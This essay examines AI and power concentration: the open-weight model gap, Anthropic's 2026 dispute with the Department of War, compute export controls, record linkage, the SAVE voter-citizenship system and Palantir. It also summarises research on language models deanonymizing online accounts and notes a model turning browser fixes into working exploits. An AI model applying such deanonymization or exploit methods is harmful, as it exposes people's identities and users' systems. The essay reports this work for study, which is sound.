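Epoch AI measures how many months the best open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Between January and May 2026 the gap averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was compared with. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, ahead of GPT-5, then eight months old, but behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. An earlier analysis of January 2023 to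 October 2025 found an average gap of three months.

The true gap is probably larger than four months. Developers can tune their models for public benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may do this more aggressively. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists later estimates of six to seven months for cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about seven for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

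A half-year lag matters less for some purposes than for others. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding tasks that had helped to raise Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Epoch AI's October estimate for cyber capabilities was also based on GLM 5.3. Although the model was six to seven months behind, it could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

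Some owners of compute release open-weight models themselves. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, and Google released the weights of Gemma 4 in April 2026 while keeping its stronger Gemini models closed. Google may not lose much by giving a model away, because it rents out servers that people can use to run it.

Running a model takes far less compute than training one, but large models still need expensive hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory to load, while a good laptop has 32. A server with eight data-centre chips can hold it and costs a few hundred thousand dollars. A university or a city government could afford one, but few households could. Households can use smaller models, which Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 took a year or less to match what the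 best models could do.

Owning a lot of compute still matters when everyone has the same model, because the owner can run more copies. A company with 100,000 chips can put thousands of times as many copies of the model to work on a problem as a university with eight. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, expects AI use to spread widely while a few companies do most of the production, and sees the same pattern in personal computers and the internet. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, say open models might fail to spread power because the best closed models may keep their lead and because people may need capital to profit from the open ones. Both conditions seem to have held in late 2026.

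The best evidence for the second premise comes from models that companies hold back. Epoch AI's index covers only models with enough public test results, and leading companies don't always release their best ones. If a company keeps a new model to itself for three months, an open-weight developer four months behind the public models is seven months behind the company. In April 2026 Anthropic offered a powerful new model, Mythos, to selected organisations for defensive security work, and for a while it could decide who used it. This kind of control ends when a competitor catches up, but a company that keeps improving its models can then withhold a better one.

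### Anthropic and the Department of War

A company that controls access to a leading model might not gain political power from it. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government publicly disagreed about how the military could use the company's Claude models, and their dispute is a good test of the third premise.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

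According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic on February 24 that he had many other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created with foreign saboteurs in mind. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it.

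Anthropic sued in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. She noted that the Department of War was free to choose another supplier, which nobody disputed. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a 2018 law. The majority held that it was up to the president and the secretary to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, since it has reversed similar rulings before. The Civil Rights Litigation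 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

In practice the government mostly prevailed, whatever the courts eventually decide. It didn't get Claude without restrictions, but it could use other companies' models instead. Google's Gemini was already on the department's AI portal, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products by October 5. It had planned to stop by the end of August but took longer because so many of its systems used Claude.

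Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to get the outcomes you want, even if others resist. By this definition, Anthropic had the power to refuse but little power over what the military did. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" about power concentration. If so, it is mostly a warning about governments that pressure AI companies. The government, which already commanded the military, came out ahead, as the studies of reinforcement politics would suggest.

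The two courts also emphasised different facts about how much control a company has over its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The limits on its use were purely contractual. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic also trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both can be true, because a developer can shape a model before delivery even if it can't alter it or shut it down afterwards. A customer that uses a model on the developer's servers is in a weaker position, because the developer can cut off its access.

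The government's supporters took seriously the idea that suppliers gain power. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief on the government's side, argued that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The concern was reasonable, and the delay in replacing Claude is some evidence for it.

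Mythos is a partial exception to the government's success. In April, while the Department of War was trying to get rid of Claude, White House officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic, and news reports cited in Judge Lin's order said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. In September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was still not entirely aligned on the company. Anthropic seems to have had more influence when it offered something that competitors couldn't yet match. We can't infer from one dispute how much more influence it would have had as the only company with a leading model, or in a country with no AI companies of its own.

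### Harari's argument that AI favours tyranny

The closest modern parallel to the mainframe forecasts is *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, a 2018 article in *The Atlantic* by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari argued that democracies did better than dictatorships in the late twentieth century because they were better at processing information. Democracies spread the work across many people and organisations, while dictatorships tried to bring all information and decisions to one place, where nobody could make sense of it all. He suggested that AI might reverse this advantage, because it can process enormous amounts of information centrally and learns better when it has more. For example, a government that made all its citizens share their DNA and medical records could overtake countries with stronger privacy protections in medical research.

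This resembles the argument from Grosch's law, with better learning in place of cheaper calculation. In both, the central system works better, so central rule should follow. Harari wrote only that this might happen, and thought that laws on data ownership could prevent it.

Harari was probably right if he meant that AI could remove one obstacle to running a country from the centre. But dictatorships have other problems with information, so it doesn't follow that AI favours tyranny. A central computer can only use what people give it, and officials who fear punishment have reason to hide bad news or may refuse to share information at all. *How Not to Network a Nation* (Benjamin Peters, 2016) describes how Viktor Glushkov, a Soviet computer scientist, spent years promoting a national computer network for planning the economy. The network would have suited a centralised state, but ministries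 fought to keep control of their own information, and the government never built it.

The record since 2018 is only weak evidence for or against Harari's argument. Private American companies developed the leading models of 2026 without a state database of a billion people. But his argument was also about how governments would use AI to rule, and we can't learn much about that from how those models were developed.

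Harari's book *Nexus* (2024) is more balanced, keeping the worry about central control but adding that AI endangers dictators too. A ruler who relies on an algorithm to know what is happening could become its puppet, as Harari thinks the Roman emperor Tiberius became the puppet of Sejanus, the commander who controlled what information reached him. Harari also doubts that decentralised technology protects democracy. If 51% of users must approve each decision, a government that controls 51% of the accounts can approve whatever it wants. By focusing on who controls the accounts, Harari avoids the mistake of inferring freedom from many small machines.

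### AI Now and the power of large companies

In *Artificial Power* (2025), Brennan, Kak and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, argue that a few technology companies already own the cloud services, data and routes to customers that anyone selling AI needs, so new companies depend on the giants they hope to compete with. They argue that the giants use this position to win political favours, for instance by claiming that regulation would help China or by making themselves too important to fail. The report also covers power over workers, patients and benefit claimants, who often have no say in whether an employer or agency uses AI on them.

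This is a better argument than one based on hardware alone, because it explains how ownership could lead to political influence. It also depends less on the open-weight gap. If the best models were free, their developers would lose much of their ability to charge for them, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google could still charge for running them. Chip counts would identify which companies to study, but testing the argument would require looking at prices, profits, lobbying and the laws that companies manage to block.

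The dispute with the Department of War is some evidence against the idea that AI companies can dictate terms to governments. It is weaker evidence about ordinary lobbying, in which companies ask for things that officials may already want to give them, because a company can lose a public fight with the military and still get what it wants on tax or competition law.

### Chips that governments can withhold

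The best defence of the hardware argument is that AI chips come through a few suppliers that governments can restrict. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes compute easier to control than data or algorithms. Chips are physical, so officials can count them and withhold them, and large data centres are hard to hide. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips. Since 2022 the United States has used this concentration of supply to limit China's access to those chips, although it has repeatedly changed the rules.

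However, mainframes also came from a few suppliers, and governments restricted their sale. IBM made most of the world's mainframes in the 1960s. In the mid-1960s, the US government refused to let another American company, Control Data, sell its fastest computer to France's nuclear weapons programme. France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968, and the refusal helped persuade it to subsidise its own computer industry.

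A refusal to sell computing hardware probably does more damage now than it did in 1966. An organisation then could do a lot with one good computer and keep it for years, whereas a company that wants to train leading models today needs tens of thousands of chips, and better ones come out every year or two. Even so, Chinese companies have made most of the best open-weight models under chip export restrictions, including the Kimi and GLM models, and have generally stayed within a year of the leaders. They used stockpiled chips, weaker chips that the rules allowed, smuggled chips and servers abroad. The restrictions may have limited how many copies of their models these companies can run more than how good the models are.

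### When ownership of compute is good evidence

Inferring power from compute ownership is reasonable when the other side has no substitute and can't force the owner to cooperate. A start-up that rents all its servers from one cloud company is in this position if it would go bankrupt before it could move. So is a country that has no chip makers and whose only supplier belongs to an unfriendly government. In both cases it helps to know how long the weaker side could manage without the supply and how long it would take to find another. The Department of War, by contrast, needed about seven months to replace Claude and could wait that long.

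Ownership is much poorer evidence of a company's power over its own government, which can tax it, regulate it, buy from its competitors or arrest its managers. The company's legal position and what courts will allow matter more. Some forecasters think this could change if AI labour replaced the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every government needs, but that claim is about AI's capabilities rather than who owns the chips.

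The inference is weakest when it concerns how a country treats its own people. If one country owned every AI chip in the world, all the others would have a serious problem, but you still couldn't tell from that whether the country's citizens could vote their government out.

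## One central file or many linked records

The fear of the National Data Center also rested on the idea that the government would copy everything it knew about people into one file on one machine, where a curious official could look someone up. But an official able to query several agencies and join their answers could learn the same facts even if each agency kept its own records. A central file was easier to describe in a headline, but linking records has turned out to be the more common way for the US government to combine facts about people.

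The two arrangements differ in what an agency would still have if it lost every connection to the agencies that answer its queries. With a central file, it would keep all the records, but if it relied purely on links, it would have only the records it had collected itself.

The difference matters for forecasting because a central file is easier to spot than linked records. A central file needs machines, a budget and often a legislature's approval, while two agencies can link their records with a written agreement and some way of recognising the same person in both sets. Someone who watches only for a central file makes a framing error, because they could correctly report for decades that no such file exists while agencies get better at joining their records.

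### What Dunn and Baran noticed

As early as 1965, Edgar Dunn, the Bureau of the Budget's consultant, called "record association" the "paramount need" in his report on the data center, which Kraus quotes. Dunn thought the worst failing of federal statistics was that nobody could connect one set of data with another to see how different activities affected each other, a problem that moving all the tapes into one building would not fix.

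The Kaysen committee wanted its centre to set standards for future data collection, partly so that researchers could cross-link as much data as possible. Agencies could have followed such standards without sending their tapes to Washington, so this part of the plan didn't really need a centre.

Dunn recommended links to improve statistics, whereas Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, warned Congress about them. *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), a blog post, reprints part of his testimony. Baran expected that separate file systems would one day be widely interconnected, and he wanted rules ready for who could query one system from another. He also wanted each system to record who had asked for what, and to alert a human operator if one source made an unusual number of inquiries across several files.

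Congressman Frank Horton asked Baran whether engineers could build a computer that gave out only statistics. Baran replied that perhaps they could, if they knew every question that anyone would want to ask in the future. Otherwise they would have to keep the raw records. A statistical file and a file of dossiers can therefore contain the same data and differ only in the questions that people are allowed to ask.

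After the plan for the centre failed, the agencies kept their own files. The Senate inquiry of 1974 counted 858 federal data banks. An earlier Senate survey had concluded that the confidentiality rules for such files sometimes meant little or went unenforced. There are 367,653 ways to pair 858 data banks. Nearly all of those pairs would be useless, but the number of files is a poor guide to what the government could learn by combining them.

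### How a computer decides that two records match

Record linkage means deciding which entries in separate files refer to the same person and joining them. The term goes back to at least 1946, when Halbert Dunn, the head of the US vital statistics office (not the Dunn associated with the data center), imagined each person's life as a book whose pages are kept in different offices. The hard part is matching the records, because people misspell their names, change them when they marry, and share them with strangers.

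In 1959 the Canadian geneticist Howard Newcombe and his colleagues described how a computer could weigh this sort of evidence, using birth and marriage records from British Columbia. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics bureau, then worked out the mathematics in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969).

For each field that the two files share, such as surname, their method needs two probabilities:

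- *m* is the probability that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person. It is less than 1 because of errors and changes.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees if the records belong to two different people. It is high for a field with few possible values.

If the field agrees, the odds that the records belong to the same person rise by a factor of *m*/*u*. If it disagrees, they change by a factor of (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), which is normally much less than 1. Here are some made-up but plausible values:

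| Field | *m* | *u* | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 to 1 for | 20 to 1 against |
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 0.00004 | 24,250 to 1 for | 33 to 1 against |
| Sex | 0.98 | 0.5 | 1.96 to 1 for | 25 to 1 against |

Now suppose that two files cover the same million people. Each record in one file has a single true partner among the million records in the other, so the odds that a randomly chosen pair belongs together are about one to a million. If the surname, date of birth and sex all agree, the odds become

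(1 / 1,000,000) × 950 × 24,250 × 1.96 ≈ 45.

So the odds are about 45 to 1 (a probability of about 98%) that the two records describe the same person, and none of the three fields alone would have given odds that high.

Statisticians usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, and they call the logarithm for each field its match weight. In base 2, the weights here are 9.9, 14.6 and 1.0, which add up to 25.4 (the individual weights are rounded). Adding −19.9 for the starting odds of one to a million gives 5.5, and 2 to the power of 5.5 is about 45 again.

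The same calculation shows why officials care so much about identity numbers. If a woman changed her surname between the two files, the odds fall to about 420 to 1 against a match, so the computer will miss her. But both files might also contain the last four digits of her Social Security number. There are 10,000 possible endings, so if *m* is 0.98, agreement multiplies the odds by 9,800. The odds are then about 23 to 1 in favour of a match, even though the surnames differ.

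Fellegi and Sunter's rule has two cut-offs. The computer links pairs that score above the higher one, rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a clerk. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen rates of wrong links and missed links, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for the clerk. In practice, a computer can't compare all trillion pairs in two files of a million records, so programmers usually have it compare only records that share a detail, such as year of birth.

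Multiplying the factors assumes that the fields are independent, which is not always true. Twins share a date of birth and usually a surname, so agreement on both is much weaker evidence that two records belong to the same twin. The method also only assesses whether two records are about the same person, not whether the information in them is correct.

### Computer matching and dataveillance

Less than ten years after the data center's defeat, the US government began large-scale computer matching, which compares two sets of records to find people who appear in both. In 1977 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare started Project Match, which compared welfare rolls with lists of federal employees to find employees claiming benefits they weren't entitled to.

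Lawyers at the Civil Service Commission at first objected that the government had not collected the commission's employment records to look for welfare fraud, and that nothing suggested any particular employee had broken the law. The match went ahead anyway, under an exception in the Privacy Act of 1974. One agency gave another its tapes, so nobody had to build a new system.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that the number of federal matches nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984. Its report *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986) concluded that matching and computer networks were leading to a "de facto national database" on most Americans. The Office understood that this did not require a central file, though it still described the result as if it were one.

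Roger Clarke, an Australian computer scientist, gave a more exact account in *Information Technology and Dataveillance* (1988). He defined "dataveillance" as the systematic use of personal data systems to investigate or monitor people's actions or communications. Personal dataveillance follows someone who is already of interest, while mass dataveillance searches the records of a whole group to find out who might be. Project Match was mass dataveillance, because the computer checked every employee's record and nearly all of them had done nothing wrong.

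Clarke thought that a single central database was unnecessary, and he named three conditions that would do instead:

1. Different organisations keep a range of personal data systems, each for its own purpose.
2. Networks connect at least some of those systems.
3. The systems identify people consistently.

Clarke wrote after a decade of matching, so he was partly describing what governments were already doing. But the conditions are useful for judging later systems because they identify what to look for if there is no central file.

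### The link between Homeland Security and Social Security

SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) meets all three conditions. The Department of Homeland Security runs it so that other government bodies can check someone's citizenship or immigration status. The best account of how it works is in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an order from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

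Congress created SAVE in 1986 to check noncitizens who applied for certain benefits. For almost forty years it mainly searched DHS immigration records. Officials looked up one person at a time and generally had to supply that person's immigration number. Most people born in the United States don't have one, so SAVE ordinarily couldn't confirm that they were citizens.

Some states, which had been using SAVE to check their voter rolls since 2005, wanted more than this. In 2024 and 2025 five states sued the federal government, claiming that they couldn't get a meaningful answer from SAVE to most of their requests. So the pressure to link records came partly from the states, which doesn't fit the picture of a central government gathering information on its own initiative.

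In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS and the Social Security Administration to help states check voters' citizenship. Judge Sooknanan (2026) recounts in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* that the two agencies signed an agreement on May 15 and launched the new version a week later. They did not first give the public notice or a chance to comment. The National Data Center, by contrast, never got past studies and hearings.

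States can now check a whole list of voters at once:

1. A state uploads a spreadsheet of names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. DHS sends the spreadsheet's contents to the Social Security Administration.
3. The Social Security Administration compares them with its own records. For each voter, it tells DHS whether the name, date of birth and number match, and adds what it has on the person's citizenship, place of birth and death. If the state supplied only part of a number and there is a match, DHS also gets the full number.
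4. If there is a match but no confirmation that the voter is a living citizen, and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. An analyst looks at cases that are still unresolved.
5. The state gets the results. If SAVE hasn't confirmed that someone is a citizen, DHS tells the state to ask that person for proof.

Step 3 is record linkage using the full Social Security number, an unusually good field for this because it is nearly unique. SAVE therefore probably finds the right person's record most of the time. Most of the errors that came out in court happened because that record was out of date.

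Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and they don't have to tell the Social Security Administration when their status changes, so its records may still list them as noncitizens. Until 2025 this rarely mattered, because the agency didn't need current citizenship data for most of its work. It warned that anyone using the data for other purposes might find them out of date. DHS staff also wrote in internal documents in 2025 that the inaccuracies could produce "incomplete or false results", and that the change to SAVE was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act.

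Four naturalised citizens in Texas gave sworn statements about what happened after the state sent out notices giving people thirty days to prove their citizenship. Two did so and stayed on the rolls. The other two lost their registrations, one without knowing it. A voter in Virginia tried unsuccessfully to get the Social Security Administration to correct the record before the November 2025 elections.

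It is harder to say how common such errors are. Sooknanan cites an investigation in Travis County, Texas, which found that 25% of the people SAVE had flagged there as noncitizens had already proved their citizenship. Texas didn't dispute this. PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026) gives a lower figure from county officials, who looked into 97 flagged voters and found that at least 10%, and probably up to 21%, were citizens. If both figures describe the same 97 people, about 10 to 24 of them were citizens.

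*After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) describes a wider examination of the programme that put the share at 22%. All of these figures are shares of the people SAVE flagged, a small minority of those it checked. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) describes a December report that judged SAVE flawed but valuable as an initial screen. That seems reasonable if an official investigates each case before acting, but it is much less reassuring if a state cancels the registration of anyone who misses a letter.

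### The rulings on SAVE

The League of Women Voters and a privacy group sued in September 2025. On June 22, 2026, Sooknanan ruled that the new SAVE broke the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions, and she set it aside. She traced the Privacy Act to the 1960s proposals for a data center and wrote that Congress had acted "to prevent precisely this type of centralized data bank".

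DHS switched off the new features. But Florida, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio had settled their own lawsuit in 2025, and the settlement guaranteed that they could search by Social Security number and in bulk. On July 7 a federal judge in Florida ordered DHS to honour the settlement, and DHS restored some of the features for those four states only.

On September 4 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend the June ruling during the government's appeal, partly because the government had raised its main arguments about the Social Security Act only after it lost. The Supreme Court then suspended the ruling on September 25 at the government's request, with three justices dissenting. Its order in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) keeps the ruling suspended until the appeal is over and the Court has either declined to hear the case or decided it.

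States can therefore use the new SAVE again while the appeal continues. It probably had little effect on the November elections, because federal law stops most states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before an election.

### Is SAVE a central file?

Sooknanan begins her ruling by describing "a centralized federal database". The plaintiffs' lawyers use similar language in CREW's *Lawsuit challenges Trump administration’s illegal national citizenship database*. Sauer, the government's top Supreme Court lawyer, instead describes an online lookup service in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*. By his account, states learn from SAVE only whether it can confirm that someone is a citizen, never that someone is not.

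Both descriptions are partly right. SAVE is a link in that the Social Security Administration still holds its master file, and DHS could no longer search it if the connection between the two agencies were cut. But DHS would still have whatever it had kept from earlier searches. The D.C. Circuit notes that when a state supplies only part of a Social Security number, DHS receives the full one for its own records. States can also download the results for an entire voter list. PBS News reports that at least 67 million registrations had gone through the system by September 2026.

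So SAVE is a link that can also create a stored file, which grows as people use it. How closely that file resembles a central one depends on what DHS keeps and for how long. The government also told the courts that, while the ruling was in force, DHS officials had gone on using Social Security data "in certain cases" to look for illegal voting, so a court order to disconnect two systems evidently doesn't fully reverse the effects of linking them.

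The same lawsuit includes a separate allegation that fits the older picture much better. According to CREW, the immigration service within DHS built a "Data Lake" that combines tax, Social Security, health and labour records with state voter lists. If that is accurate, the service has a central file in the full sense, because it would still hold nearly all of those records if the connections were cut. The June ruling set aside only the new SAVE and two notices that described it, so it didn't settle the Data Lake allegation.

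Whether the system was called a central file or a set of linked records mostly didn't matter to the court's decision. The Social Security Act forbids officials to disclose certain records, and nobody disputed that this covers disclosures from one agency to another, so a link that stored nothing could still break such a rule. Congress also treated links and files alike in the 1988 law on computer matching, where it declined to authorise any national data bank that "combines, merges, or links" agencies' records.

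The label matters more for public opinion. If people object to SAVE mainly because it is centralised, DHS could delete its stored copies, keep the link and say it had dealt with the problem, while naturalised citizens would still get the same letters. Baran's proposed safeguards are a better guide because they covered queries rather than storage. He wanted a person to investigate any source that sent an unusual number of inquiries across several files. Sauer, by contrast, told the Supreme Court as a point in SAVE's favour that it had processed more than a million requests a day.

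### Palantir's work for federal agencies

Many critics expect the US government's central file to come from Palantir, a company whose software combines records from different systems. In March 2025 Trump issued another executive order, directing agencies to eliminate "information silos" by sharing unclassified records more freely. Two months later the *New York Times* reported that the administration had expanded Palantir's work and that at least four agencies, including DHS, had adopted Palantir's Foundry software. The newspaper said this could make it easier to merge the agencies' records on people.

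Palantir called the article "blatantly untrue". The company said that it processes data for its customers but doesn't control that data, and that the agencies that license its software decide what anyone can do with their data. It also said that it doesn't collect data to spy on Americans unlawfully.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Palantir itself keeps a file on every American, but it doesn't address whether agencies are using the software to join their records, which Palantir says is up to them. Foundry organises records from many sources around things such as people and places. A customer can copy data into it or leave the data where they are, so the same product can support a central file or a set of links. Four agencies that each have their own copy of Foundry have not yet joined their records, although using the same software would make that easier.

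The evidence about a single agency is better. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described ELITE, a Palantir tool for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the DHS agency that deports people. ELITE shows possible targets on a map, brings up a dossier on each and scores how likely the person's address is to be current. Some of the addresses came from the health department, which runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The map gives an official much of what people feared in 1966 that the data center would provide, using records that other agencies collected for their own purposes, as Project Match did.

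### China's social credit score

The idea of a central file also shaped what people outside China believed about its social credit system. In the popular version, the state watches everything each citizen does and sums it up in a single score. In 2018, US Vice President Mike Pence warned that China's rulers aimed to have an "Orwellian system" in place by 2020.

The Chinese government published a plan for social credit in 2014, with goals for 2020, but it never introduced a national score for individuals. A few places tried out points systems, including the small city of Rongcheng, which started each resident with 1,000 points. The finance company Ant also ran a voluntary commercial score, Sesame Credit, which foreign reporters often confused with the government's plans. Much of the rest of the system concerns whether companies obey regulations.

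The part that most affects individuals is a set of blacklists. The best known is the Chinese courts' list of people who could obey a judgment, usually to pay a debt, but haven't. The courts share it with other organisations, including airlines and railways, which refuse to sell those people certain tickets. The Associated Press reported that blacklists had stopped people from buying plane tickets 17.5 million times in 2018. A shared list and a national identity number were enough to block these purchases, so someone who was waiting for the score could have concluded in 2020 that nothing had happened.

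China does have central files. In Xinjiang, where the authorities detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the system's phone app and reported in 2019 that the system collected data from checkpoints, phones and home visits, and flagged people for officers to investigate. This is close to what the newspapers of 1966 had in mind. Most accounts of the imaginary social credit score treated the whole country as if it worked this way, which obscured the fact that the worst system was run by the police in one region.

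### Linking accounts with language models

Agencies normally link records by matching fields that both files share, and removing names doesn't prevent this. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts, William Weld, in hospital data that the state had released without names. She matched the data to the voter list for Cambridge, where he lived, which she bought for $20. Six people on the list had his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code.

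People reveal many small facts about themselves in online comments and other ordinary writing, such as their job, the town they grew up in or the breed of their dog. Each fact works a little like a field in Fellegi and Sunter's method, but ordinary writing seemed safer than structured records because it has no set fields for details like date of birth. Until recently, somebody had to read all the comments to find these facts, and it was hardly ever worth the trouble.

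Language models can now link profiles by reading what people have written. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model first picks out identifying details from someone's writing. The system then searches another set of profiles for the most similar ones, and a model compares the best candidates and decides whether any of them is the same person. The search reduces the number of comparisons, just as comparing only records that share a year of birth does, because having a model consider every pair would take far too long.

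They tested this by matching accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, with LinkedIn profiles, and by matching Reddit accounts with each other. At best, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost no true matches at that accuracy.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li did something similar with interviews that Anthropic had published about how people use AI at work. Li used widely available models with web search to examine 24 of the interviews with scientists and linked six to particular scientific works, which in some cases was enough to identify the interviewee.

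Both experiments have limits. Lermen and colleagues needed people who had linked their own Hacker News and LinkedIn accounts, so that the correct matches were known. They removed the obvious clues before the test, but people who don't mind being identified probably write less carefully than people who do. The other experiment's result, six of 24, comes from a small sample, and scientists who talk about their research are unusually easy to look up. If one proposed match in ten is wrong, an employer or a police force that acts on the results without checking will regularly act against the wrong person.

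Even so, these results weaken Clarke's third condition, that systems have to identify people consistently, because a model in the experiments identified people from what they had written, without any shared number or name. Baran's safeguards don't help much here, because they depend on the people who run the files. Someone can link public web pages without asking any agency for access, and no operator will notice an unusual number of inquiries.

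## Data that people hand over for convenience, and the firms that collect it

Language models can trace some online comments to their writers, who chose to post them. Few forecasters of the mainframe era gave much weight to such voluntary disclosure. They mostly pictured a state that took data from unwilling citizens through tax returns, census forms and police files.

Voluntary disclosure means giving personal data to a service in return for convenience, credit or companionship, without legal compulsion. It includes disclosure by someone who dislikes handing over the data but needs a card to book a hotel room. Leaving voluntary disclosure out of the forecasts was a framing error, because even a complete list of the forms the government would make Americans fill in would not have covered their web searches, their messages or most of their purchases.

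### How general the omission was

Holt argues that the hearings of 1966 and 1967 concentrated on the state, so legislators overlooked the danger of private companies holding the data, and that companies then filled the gap left by the National Data Center. Holt is largely right about the hearings, but the data center's defeat probably made little difference to companies. Lenders wanted to know whether particular people paid their debts, and a statistical center was never supposed to disclose that. They also already had another source. According to *Database Panic*, a history of how American credit bureaus adopted computers, the Credit Data Corporation opened the first computerized bureau in Los Angeles in 1965, a year before the hearings.

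Holt names Senator Edward Long as an exception because Long warned of a "Frankenstein monster" if the planners ignored "individual, private interests". In context, Long seems to have meant the interests of individuals as opposed to those of the government, which is a reasonable concern but not a warning about companies.

The hearings did lead Congress to the credit bureaus, which *Database Panic* calls their more startling discovery. According to Financial History (2017), *Life* magazine had already ranked the bureaus' ability to gather information alongside that of the FBI and the KGB in the early 1950s. Gallagher held hearings on the bureaus in 1968, and in 1970 Congress passed a law that let people dispute what was in their credit files. That year Alan Westin, one of the bureaus' main critics, attacked the Retail Credit Company, which later became Equifax, for files that mixed facts with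 rumours about people's marriages, sex lives and politics.

So the omission was narrower than Holt suggests, because well-informed people knew by 1970 that companies kept files on Americans. But they mostly described a private version of the secret dossier, which investigators compiled from lenders and neighbours without the person's knowledge. Westin's own forecast for *Playboy* in 1968 also leaned towards government surveillance. He predicted that by 1975 Americans would live in a "record-control society". Gizmodo's *In Dystopian 1975, The Government’s “Snooping Machine” Watches Us All* reproduces a scene from the forecast in which a camera at a tollgate reads a commuter's number plate and a computer checks it against lists of wanted people and stolen cars. Hardly anyone described people supplying the information themselves and enjoying it.

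### Paul Armer on electronic payments

The clearest exception was Paul Armer, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation. In his February 1968 testimony to Long's subcommittee, *Privacy Aspects of the Cashless and Checkless Society* (Armer, 1968), he argued that Americans were heading for a system that recorded nearly everything they bought, and that nobody would have to impose it on them. Shoppers liked credit cards because they could carry less cash and pay later. Shops liked them because people who can buy on credit buy more. Banks were struggling with the cost of processing cheques, while the cost of computing was falling by a factor of ten every four years.

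Some people thought this cost would limit the system, since nobody would spend ten cents to record the sale of a ten-cent candy bar. Armer replied that the average cost might well fall to one cent. Once nearly all payments went through the system, the cost of adding one more could be even lower.

Armer named four things that determine how much a payment system threatens privacy:

1. the share of transactions it records
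2. how much detail about each transaction reaches the computer
3. how far the information is centralised
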